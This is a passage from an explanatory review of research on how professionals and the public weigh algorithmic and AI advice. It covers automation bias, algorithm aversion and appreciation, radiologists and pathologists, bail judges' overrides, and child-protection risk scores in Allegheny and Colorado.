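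Wrong advice can also lead people to answer when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five online experiments with 3,132 participants, who were not selected by profession. Everyone was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that their language model almost always got wrong.

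In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The results were similar when participants were shown the advice without asking for it. Across the experiments that did not pay participants for accuracy, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with AI 9.2%. Some participants with AI therefore gave wrong answers to questions they would have got right without it. In one experiment, access to AI also raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a scale from 0 to 100.

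Financial incentives helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for answering "I don't know". When reminded of these stakes before every question, participants who could consult the AI asked for its advice less often and answered "I don't know" to 8% of the questions instead of 2%. They still lost about six cents a question on average, compared with half a cent for participants without AI.

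Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants had little reason to suspect that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model. The payment rule made it worthwhile to give any answer that seemed more likely to be right than wrong, so someone who expected the AI to be right about films 60% of the time should have answered every question. The experiments show how a confident answer can lead people into error, but not that each person was irrational.

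### When following wrong advice is reasonable

The same problem affects the whole concept of automation bias. A professional who follows an aid that is right 99 times out of 100 will sometimes make a mistake by following it, and one such mistake doesn't show that relying on the aid was a bad policy.

Whether a professional should check a prompt depends on how long the check takes and what it might prevent. Suppose a mistake caused by a wrong prompt takes an hour to fix, and a check always prevents it. If one prompt in 100 is wrong, a check is worth spending at most 36 seconds on. If 30 in 100 are wrong, it is worth up to 18 minutes. When a mistake could mean a crash or an undetected cancer, a careful check may be worthwhile even if the system rarely fails.

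How much automation bias lowers overall accuracy depends on how often the system is wrong. The researchers planted errors in 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the mammography experiment, and in half of the cases given to one group of physicians. Sánchez judges the 30% rate far higher than the error rate of systems in clinical use. If the inexperienced radiologists had behaved the same way with a system that was wrong in 2% of cases, their overall accuracy would have been about 78.5%, slightly below the 79.7% they achieved with correct suggestions.

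They might have behaved differently, though. Someone who has used a system for months without noticing an error has less reason to check it than someone who has just seen several. Experiments with many planted errors may therefore overestimate how often wrong advice does harm, but underestimate how likely people are to follow any given piece of wrong advice.

Some deployed systems also make many errors. Sánchez cites an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who see one alert at a time can't easily discover these error rates, so how much they rely on a system may depend little on how accurate it is.

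### Is the bias specific to machines?

People who follow wrong advice from a computer may also follow wrong advice from any person who seems competent. To show that they favour computers, researchers therefore have to compare an automated adviser with a human one.

The 1999 experiment compared students who had an automated aid with students who had none. The aid made them less vigilant, but a human assistant who called out most of the events might have had the same effect. Sánchez describes an experiment that came closer to testing this. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent in both cases. At least for those physicians, the problem seems to have been how they took advice, whatever its source.

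Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards another person's advice, and a study of British-style general practice in which doctors moved about 54% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate of cancer risk. This difference in the weight of advice does not establish a preference for machines, because the figures come from different people doing different tasks and the algorithm may have deserved the greater weight.

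Even if people respond to human and automated advice in the same way, a faulty system can mislead far more people than a mistaken colleague, who misleads only the few who ask for an opinion. The system can give the same wrong advice to every hospital that uses it, so the hospitals' errors will not cancel out.

### Why the estimates vary so much

Estimates of automation bias range from 7% to 65%, partly because researchers count different things, and experiments with Dutch participants found none. Suppose a doctor receives 100 AI recommendations, 20 of them wrong. Before seeing the advice, she has the right answer in 14 of those 20 cases and the wrong answer in six. After seeing it, she switches to the wrong answer in seven of the 14 and remains wrong in the six.

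Researchers could report three different rates for the same doctor. Her harmful switches make up 7% of all consultations, but 50% of the cases in which her first answer was right and the advice was wrong. A researcher who did not record her first answers would report that she agreed with 13 of the 20 wrong recommendations, or 65%, although in six of those 13 cases the advice did not change her mind.

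The studies also use different baselines. The simulator experiment compared people with and without an aid, the mammography experiment compared right advice with wrong advice, and the pathology experiment compared experts with their own earlier answers. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of medical studies in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of an incorrect judgement by 26%. That is a relative increase, for example from 30% to about 38%, so it can't be compared directly with a 7% switching rate.

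Tasks also differ in how easily people can detect a mistake. In the simulator, people could catch a wrong instruction by glancing at a gauge, but a radiologist may have no quick way to settle a doubtful category. The pathologists with more professional experience and more confidence in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. But those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a professional's confidence in an assisted decision may come partly from the advice itself.

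## Why do professionals also discount good advice or follow it selectively?

People who rely less on an AI, as the more experienced pathologists did, avoid some of its mistakes but also miss some of its good advice. In experiments, radiologists and national security professionals gave too little weight to algorithms. Other experiments suggest that people follow advice mainly when it agrees with what they already think, and such advice can't correct their mistakes.

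### How researchers measure discounting

Researchers often express discounting as a low weight of advice, meaning that people move only a small part of the way from their first estimate to the advice. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the truth, and guessed again. Someone who guessed 143 pounds and then 152 would have a weight of advice of (152 − 143) / (163 − 143) = 9/20, or 0.45. With a second guess of 149, it would be 6/20, or 0.30.

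People can respond to advice in different ways and still produce the same average weight. An average of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway towards the advice, or that half the people adopted it and the rest ignored it. The formula also fails when someone's first guess equals the advice, because it then divides by zero.

The best weight to give advice depends on how accurate it is and how far its errors overlap with the person's own, so a low weight isn't necessarily a mistake. Logg and colleagues use 0.5 as the benchmark for advice from one randomly chosen person, but people in earlier research typically gave it only 0.30 to 0.35.

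### More weight for an algorithm than for other people

The advice about the photograph was an average of earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully say it came from either other people or an algorithm. People who thought it came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from people. Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. They found it again when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and even when they predicted how much one stranger would like another on a date (0.38 against 0.26). The researchers also asked 119 academics to guess the dating result, and on average they expected the opposite.

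The same paper compared 301 online participants with 70 professionals who worked on American national security. Both groups estimated the man's weight and made three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. Among those who received the algorithm's advice, the professionals made less accurate forecasts than the online participants.

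That last result rests on only three events. In one, the advice was badly wrong, putting the chance of something that happened at 12%, so ignoring it would have helped. The experiment is better evidence that these experts discounted advice than of how much doing so usually reduces accuracy.

### Losing confidence in an algorithm that errs

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid or discount an algorithm that does better than the available human judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied it in five experiments with laboratory volunteers and online workers. In one, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and used application data to predict how well business students had done. One group began by making 15 practice predictions, a second watched a statistical model make 15, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The first three groups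 learned the true result after each prediction. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students.

The model was more accurate than the people in all five experiments. But participants who had watched it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform a human. Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation is that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, drivers tend to forgive themselves for choosing a slow route but may stop trusting a satnav that chooses one.

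Letting people adjust an algorithm's predictions slightly can reduce their aversion to it. In a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 people to predict how 20 pupils had ranked in a maths test. Participants could use a model, which they were told was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to ten points. Those who chose the adjustable model changed its predictions by less than five points on average. In another experiment in the paper, the size of the permitted adjustment made no difference to how many people chose the model.

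Participants who could adjust the model made more accurate predictions overall, because more of them used it. They had no information that the model lacked, so they had little reason to expect their changes to improve it. Part of what looks like distrust may therefore be reluctance to give up control. If so, letting people override a good algorithm can be worthwhile even when their overrides make its predictions slightly worse.

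### How people can both prefer and discount algorithms

Algorithm aversion and appreciation conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 experiments either preferred the model or had no preference before seeing any results. The aversion appeared once they had seen the model make mistakes, whereas Logg's participants never learned how their algorithm had performed.

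People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it would replace. In another of Logg's experiments, 88% of people chose to stake a bonus on a model's estimate rather than another participant's, but only 66% chose the model when the alternative was their own estimate. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgement.

People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still fall further short of the weight it deserves. Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one person out of 314, and others that an algorithm had combined the estimates of all 314. Participants gave the single person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, when the weights should have been about 0.5 for the person and nearly 1 for the algorithm.

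Studies from 2026 show that doctors in different specialties vary in how much they rely on AI. The pathologists described earlier gave an AI's estimates nearly as much weight as their own, while the radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gave the AI far too little weight. Experience doesn't seem to explain who uses AI well. In an analysis cited by Agarwal and colleagues, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists benefited. They also cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. That finding fits the overconfidence explanation, as does the tendency of Logg's security professionals to discount advice from people as well as algorithms.

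### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

In a study first circulated in 2023, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. For some cases the radiologists also saw an AI model's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the X-ray. The researchers judged accuracy against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

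By that standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its predictions with theirs would have been more accurate still. Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average, although it did when they saw the clinical history. The predictions improved accuracy when they strongly indicated that a condition was absent and reduced it when they were uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

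To explain this, the researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave each source of evidence. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would give each a weight of 1. These weights apply to the strength of the evidence on a logarithmic scale of odds and, unlike the weight of advice, need not add up to one.

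Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. The AI makes a prediction that is nine times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. If its evidence is independent of hers, she should raise her estimate to 90%. With a weight of 0.26 on the AI, she raises it only to 64%.

The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease and the AI puts one patient's chance at 30%. Taken alone, this prediction is evidence for the disease. The radiologist has already noticed the shadow that led the AI to its prediction, however, and she thinks the chance is 50%. Suppose also that only 40% of patients with this pair of assessments have the disease. The AI's prediction should then lower her estimate to 40%. If she treats it as independent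 evidence and gives it a weight of 0.26, she raises her estimate to 59% instead.

Encouraging her to trust the AI more would make this worse, because she would reach 79% if she gave its evidence full weight. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone only wastes some of the AI's benefit, but counting shared evidence twice can leave a radiologist worse off than if she had never seen the prediction.

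In their data, the best policy was usually to let either the AI or the radiologist decide alone. For one common finding, a cloudy area in the lung, the policy involved radiologists in 51% of cases if a missed diagnosis was harmful enough, and most of those radiologists would not see the AI's prediction. The result may not apply to newer systems, because the AI was an image classifier from 2019 and a more accurate one would deserve more weight. But a newer AI that reads the same X-ray would still share evidence with the radiologist, who could still count that evidence twice.

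### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also weigh the same advice differently depending on whom it concerns. Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it matches what they already believe, including stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*.

Participants acted as members of a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide which of the two to believe. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that human experts had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. In the second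 and third experiments, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one, El Amrani, for others.

The table gives the percentage of participants who followed the score by dismissing the lowest-scoring teacher. The figures for surnames cover only participants of Dutch descent.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
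|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| Study 2: 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Study 3: 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

People did not defer to an algorithm significantly more than to human experts in any of the studies, and the civil servants deferred to it less. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that they found no automation bias. This may be partly because participants saw the score and the evaluation side by side. Skitka's students had also shown no bias towards the computer when they could see the conflicting evidence. However, the participants did not necessarily judge well. Most of them dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation, and if the scores really were 95% accurate, they may have been discounting good advice from both the algorithm and the human experts.

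In the second study, participants were more likely to follow a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan surname than a Dutch one, but the evidence is fairly weak. If surnames made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time in the predicted direction and about 8% of the time in either direction. Most of the gap came from participants who thought human experts had produced the score. They followed it 12.9% of the time for the Moroccan surname and 6.2% for the Dutch one. Those who thought an algorithm had produced it followed it 11.6% and 10.6% of the time. The study was too small to establish that the two groups differed, but it offers little direct evidence that people follow advice from algorithms in particular selectively.

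Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite earlier experiments by Green and Chen in which members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Participants followed an algorithm more closely when it rated a black defendant high-risk or a white defendant low-risk.

Among the Dutch civil servants the pattern reversed, and they were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if she had a Moroccan surname. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most plausible reason is the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused families of fraud, often with help from an algorithm that used nationality to assess risk, and the government had resigned over their treatment weeks before the survey. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of an algorithm in government. The civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms were not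 significantly less likely to follow an algorithm's score than a human expert's.

The researchers think the civil servants may also have wanted to appear fair, particularly because the panel that invited them had links to the government. They doubt that professional training explains the difference, since other studies have found discrimination by trained officials. Because the citizens and civil servants answered at different times, the experiments can't separate the effect of the scandal from the effect of the job.

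### Police officers and advice that matches their intuition

Professionals' prior beliefs include hunches based on experience as well as stereotypes. *Can explainable AI mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms* (Selten, 2021) describes an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers that tested how such hunches affect the use of advice. Selten later published the experiment with Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen.

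In one experiment, police officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and decided how to close off the area around each crime. A mock algorithm, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, gave them advice that either matched or contradicted their professional judgement. The officers tended to follow advice that matched their intuition, and did not follow the algorithm automatically. Explaining how it had reached its advice made little difference.

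Selten sees some benefit in this tendency, because officers who compare advice with their own beliefs are less likely to follow a faulty algorithm blindly. It can also be rational to trust advice more when it matches one's own view. Suppose an officer and an algorithm each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and err independently. They are right 94% of the time when they agree, but each has only an even chance of being right when they disagree. Greater trust in matching advice is therefore a bias only if it exceeds what the evidence warrants, which depends on how accurate each source is and how much evidence they share.

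### When weighing advice becomes a search for agreement

The colleague model depends on professionals changing their minds when the advice warrants it. Suppose a caseworker judges 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly, an AI judges 80 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. On average, they will agree in 62 cases. If she follows the AI only when it agrees with her, her records will show that she accepted 62% of its recommendations, although none of them changed her decision. In the other 38 cases, she will keep her own answer and be right 14 times, when she would have been right 24 times by following the AI.

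A professional may become more confident when the AI agrees with her. If the same misleading record or stereotype influenced them both, she may stop looking for the mistake.

Douglas County told its teams to form a view before seeing the algorithm's score. This protects the view from anchoring, but it also gives people a view to defend, which may be why the teams questioned only the scores that differed from their own assessment. To weigh a score properly, a team would have to ask the same questions whether or not it agreed with the score, including which facts the score reflected and whether the team had already counted them.

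## Do real-world overrides correct the algorithm's errors or add new ones?

Caseworkers who close a high-scoring report, as the Douglas County teams sometimes did, seldom learn whether they were right. Researchers who study overrides in courts, companies and child protection agencies have the same problem. Those who have overcome it report quite different results. Most bail judges in one American city made worse decisions by overriding an algorithm, while call screeners in Allegheny County seem to have caught many of the errors caused by a software fault.

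### Outcomes that nobody sees

Court records contain evidence about lenient overrides but almost none about harsh ones. The outcome goes on record if a judge releases someone whom the algorithm recommended detaining, but if the judge detains someone whom it recommended releasing, nobody finds out whether that person would have turned up for court. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

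Suppose a judge hears 100 cases and releases 80 defendants, 12 of whom (15%) miss court or are arrested again. An algorithm would also have released 80 people, including 70 of the same defendants, nine of whom missed court or were arrested again. The judge kept the algorithm's other ten in jail. The algorithm's rate would have been between 11% (9 in 80), if all ten had stayed out of trouble, and 24% (19 in 80), if none had. We therefore can't tell from the court records whether the judge did better or worse than the algorithm.

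The problem is just as bad with real data. In a study of bail, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tried the best and worst assumptions about detained defendants and found that anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges might have done worse than the algorithm.

Other organisations also can't observe some outcomes. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. A child protection agency learns little about the families it doesn't visit, and its visits may change what happens to the families it does visit.

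Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Researchers can then use the behaviour of people released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by strict judges would have behaved. When an agency introduces a tool, or attaches a recommendation only to scores below a cut-off, researchers can compare decisions before and after the change, or above and below the cut-off, provided nothing else changed at the same point. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign which cases come with a score, then compare later outcomes for everyone in each group, whatever the staff decided about them.

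### Bail judges who departed from the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used the first of these methods to study 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended detention in about 16% of cases. The judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 54% of the cases where it recommended detention and 12% of those where it recommended release.

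The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released. By extending the line, they estimated that a judge who released everyone would see a misconduct rate of 14.7%. They repeated this for defendants below each risk-score cut-off to estimate how the algorithm would have done if it had released only the lowest-scoring 70%, 80% or 90%. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that judges who preferred to release more people would not look less skilled.

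At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than they would have by picking the same number of defendants at random, though that estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. The 90% estimate hardly depends on how far the researchers extrapolated, since a more cautious method still put at least 87% of judges behind the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90% in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

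The defendants whom judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, higher than the estimated 14.7% for all defendants. The city could therefore have lowered the rate by releasing everyone, but more people would have committed misconduct. Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those 83 committed misconduct, compared with nearly 15 if all 100 had been released.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Individual estimates were too noisy to identify exactly which judges these were, so the researchers compared the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the others. Relative to the algorithm, the first group raised misconduct by 3.5 points and the others lowered it by 1.5. The difference was not just luck, because a judge who looked one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of the period was, on average, 0.69 points worse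 in the second.

The stronger judges did not override less often. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference, although former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not use. When the researchers predicted each judge's decisions from the facts that the algorithm also used, the groups looked almost identical.

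The weaker judges were more reluctant to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact was a particularly good predictor of misconduct. They were more willing to release defendants for whom pretrial officers had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, which did predict misconduct. They also overreacted to recent cases. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for homicide or another serious violent felony while on release, they lowered their release rate for unrelated defendants by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate barely changed after such cases.

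Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey. The stronger ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources when setting cash bail, and less to demographics such as race. This is only suggestive with so few respondents, but it agrees with the court records, in which the stronger judges were more likely to impose conditions such as drug treatment and less likely to demand money.

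### When a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

Kentucky introduced the bail algorithm's scores and recommendations at different times, which makes it possible to separate their effects. According to the summary in Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), judges saw predicted risk but no recommendation until June 2011. From then on, they also received a recommendation, but only if the score fell below a cut-off.

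Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. If judges had been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases, they would now be lenient in 65 to 70. The predictions were the same as before, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright suggests that judges expected less blame for mistakes because they could point to the recommendation if a released defendant committed a crime.

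Judges may override some scores to avoid blame rather than to correct an error. A judge might detain a defendant scored as low-risk, without believing the score is wrong, because a release that goes badly would attract more blame than an unnecessary detention.

Kentucky's judges also used the tool unevenly. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, a 2019 paper by Albright found that the racial gap in incarceration grew after the tool was introduced, for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, which can widen the statewide gap even if each judge treats everyone alike. Judges also overrode predictions of low or moderate risk more often when the defendant was black, so two people with the same score could receive different decisions.

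### Sentencing in Virginia

It is harder to tell whether an override was right or wrong in sentencing than in bail decisions. A judge who sets bail in the mid-Atlantic city is allowed to consider only the risk of misconduct, while a sentencing judge can pursue several purposes at once.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores to use in sentencing people for felonies. In a 2019 version of the paper, they reported that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones, although judges appeared to use the scores less over time. But they detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Judges had been told explicitly that risk assessment was supposed to reduce the prison population, according to the abstract of Stevenson's lecture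 in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021).

The judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges had other aims. In simulations, following the recommendations strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. This suggests that judges had been lenient with young defendants whom the algorithm rated as risky. Youth tends to raise the predicted chance of reoffending, but many people think it makes an offender less blameworthy. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence for that reason may agree entirely with the prediction.

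### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Employers can measure the results of their choices only for the people they hire. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, deals with this by comparing managers instead of applicants. The study covers 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs and let managers overrule it.

Managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires overall, according to Angelova and colleagues' summary of the finding. If managers had been acting on something useful they noticed in interviews, those who overruled the test more often should have ended up with workers at least as good as those hired by other managers with similar applicants. Some of their exceptions may have been good, but the bad ones outweighed them. A high override rate was a warning sign among these managers, whereas the bail judges' override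 rates had no clear relation to skill.

### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's software fault let researchers see how call screeners reacted to wrong scores. The fault came mostly from database queries that returned zero instead of a family's past records. The screeners could still open the correct records themselves.

The 2022 version of the study by De-Arteaga and colleagues covers 12,680 reports from before the tool was introduced and 10,946 from afterwards, all of which staff could choose whether to investigate. The tool clearly changed their decisions. The share they investigated rose from 65% to 77% among reports whose correct score met the threshold for the "mandatory" flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest.

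Among reports with the same correct score, staff were more likely to investigate when the tool had shown too low a score than when it had shown the correct one. After adjusting for the type of allegation, the month and the worker, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high. Among the reports that staff investigated, those with understated scores had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. The fault did not affect reports at random, so these families may have been unusually risky in ways that even the correct score missed. But a screener reading the file ought to notice such risks, and that would mean staff avoided omission errors by looking beyond the score.

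The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Only 41 reports were wrongly flagged. Staff investigated these more often than reports that were correctly left unflagged, and the investigations may have been less likely to lead to services. This hints at automation bias when staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a report, but with so few cases it could be chance.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also calculated which reports the tool would have chosen if it had acted alone and investigated the same number.

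| | Reports involving a Black child | Other reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 68% investigated | 59% investigated | 9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 62% investigated | 53% investigated | 9 points |
| The tool alone | 66% investigated | 51% investigated | 15 points |

A 2022 study of Allegheny screeners by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, described by GroupLens, found a similar pattern over four years of decisions. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and the screeners reduced it to 9 points.

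Screeners narrowed the racial gap by considering other information in every case, which diluted the score's effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant difference by race in how closely screeners followed the score. The smaller gap does not prove good judgement, because workers who ignored the tool and tossed a coin in half the cases would also have halved its gap. The reports with understated scores are better evidence of good judgement, since coin tosses would not have picked out the families who turned out to need services.

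### Trials that gave workers a score at random

Unlike the Allegheny comparisons, the trial by Grimon and Mills in another Colorado county can show whether children were safer, because it tracked hospital records for 4,681 children over 17 months. The trial randomized whether the team handling a family could see the family's score, and a family stayed in the same group if it was reported again.

The 21% fall in injury admissions amounts to about 13 admissions per 100 children instead of 17. If the score made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. An index combining injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a change at least that large just under 5% of the time. The researchers had specified the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. The share of children with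 the most extreme levels of harm fell from 1.5% to 0.6%. The trial found no clear effect on new reports to the agency or removals from home, but it was too small to detect a moderate change in removals.

The improvement seems to have come from choosing different families to investigate. Teams with the score investigated about as many children as before, but investigators found injuries on 11% of them instead of 6%. The children these teams decided not to investigate also had fewer worrying kinds of hospital visits later than the children whom teams without the score decided not to investigate. Since the agency investigated neither group, that difference reflects which children the teams chose.

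Their notes give some idea of how they did it. The score summarised the family's history but not the current allegation. Teams who saw the score wrote more often about custody, siblings, and what was new or urgent. Grimon and Mills think the score may have saved them effort piecing together the history, leaving more attention for the current allegation. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

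Grimon and Mills estimated how the algorithm would have done without the teams if it had sent investigators to the highest-scoring 30% of children, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Teams that had the score did at least about as well, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Among children who scored 20 and whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams didn't have the score and 0.1 above when they did. A mandatory investigation rule would therefore have caught less additional harm when teams had the score.

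A second trial, in Northampton County, had a different result. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) followed 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the rest. Later maltreatment reports fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened. These supervisors acted on the score much more directly than the Colorado teams, which hardly changed how often they investigated high-scoring children. The fall in reports warrants some caution, because Grimon and Mills consider new reports a noisy measure that depends on who happens to see a child.

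### What the useful overrides had in common

The bail study by Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had the algorithm's advice with the algorithm alone, whereas both child protection trials compared staff who had a score with staff who did not. It is quite possible that the bail judges decided better with the advice than they would have without it, but still lost some of its benefit through their overrides.

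Even so, the more successful overrides used relevant information that the displayed score lacked. Allegheny's screeners could read the records that the fault had turned into zeros. The Colorado teams knew what the caller had alleged. The stronger bail judges considered mental health and addiction, which the algorithm did not use.

Extra information alone was not enough, since the weaker judges had the same reports as the stronger ones but used the wrong parts of them. The city's procedure also gave judges little chance to learn more, because they usually decided from the written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The Colorado workers, by contrast, discussed each family in teams of about five and knew which information the score covered. Grimon and Mills argue that giving staff exclusive access to some evidence may have helped by making clear what they could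 add. Their study did not test this directly, and withholding useful data from an algorithm could also make its advice worse.

### Goals that the prediction leaves out

One objection to all these comparisons is that judges and caseworkers are not trying to predict a single outcome. Allegheny County DHS (2024) lists three aims for its tool: missing fewer signs of future maltreatment, making fewer intrusive visits to low-risk families, and using data more consistently. A score for the chance that a child will be removed from home can serve those aims, but a worker may have to disregard it to achieve them.

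The law may also require staff to depart from the score. In the Colorado county, staff must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score. They should not investigate a high-scoring family if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills also note that, within the previous year, the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have achieved little. A researcher who counted every departure from the score as an error would misjudge these decisions.

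The objection is much weaker in the bail study. The law there required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and Angelova and colleagues checked whether the weaker judges had other goals. When they counted only violent crimes, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, the great majority of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The same was true within groups of defendants defined by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge. The weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, since the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer.

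Virginia's judges are easier to defend, because giving young people shorter sentences is a recognisable aim with a downside that others can debate. Detaining one defendant because a different one committed a violent crime, or overriding a low-risk prediction more often when the defendant is black, is hard to justify in that way.

Electoral pressure can also change decisions without making them more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges became much more likely just before their re-election votes to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but returned to their usual habits soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so following the algorithm more often did little to improve public safety.

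## How do frontline public officials use algorithmic advice in daily work?

The bail judges who followed recommendations to detain more often just before an election were using the same algorithm as before, but the pressure on them had changed. Police officers, social workers and job centre clerks also work under pressure from queues, supervisors and procedures. Survey experiments with officials leave out most of these pressures, and *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that researchers need to study such work where it happens. Those who have done so found that some officials almost never question algorithmic advice, while others ignore advice of a similar kind.

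### Why frontline officials have discretion

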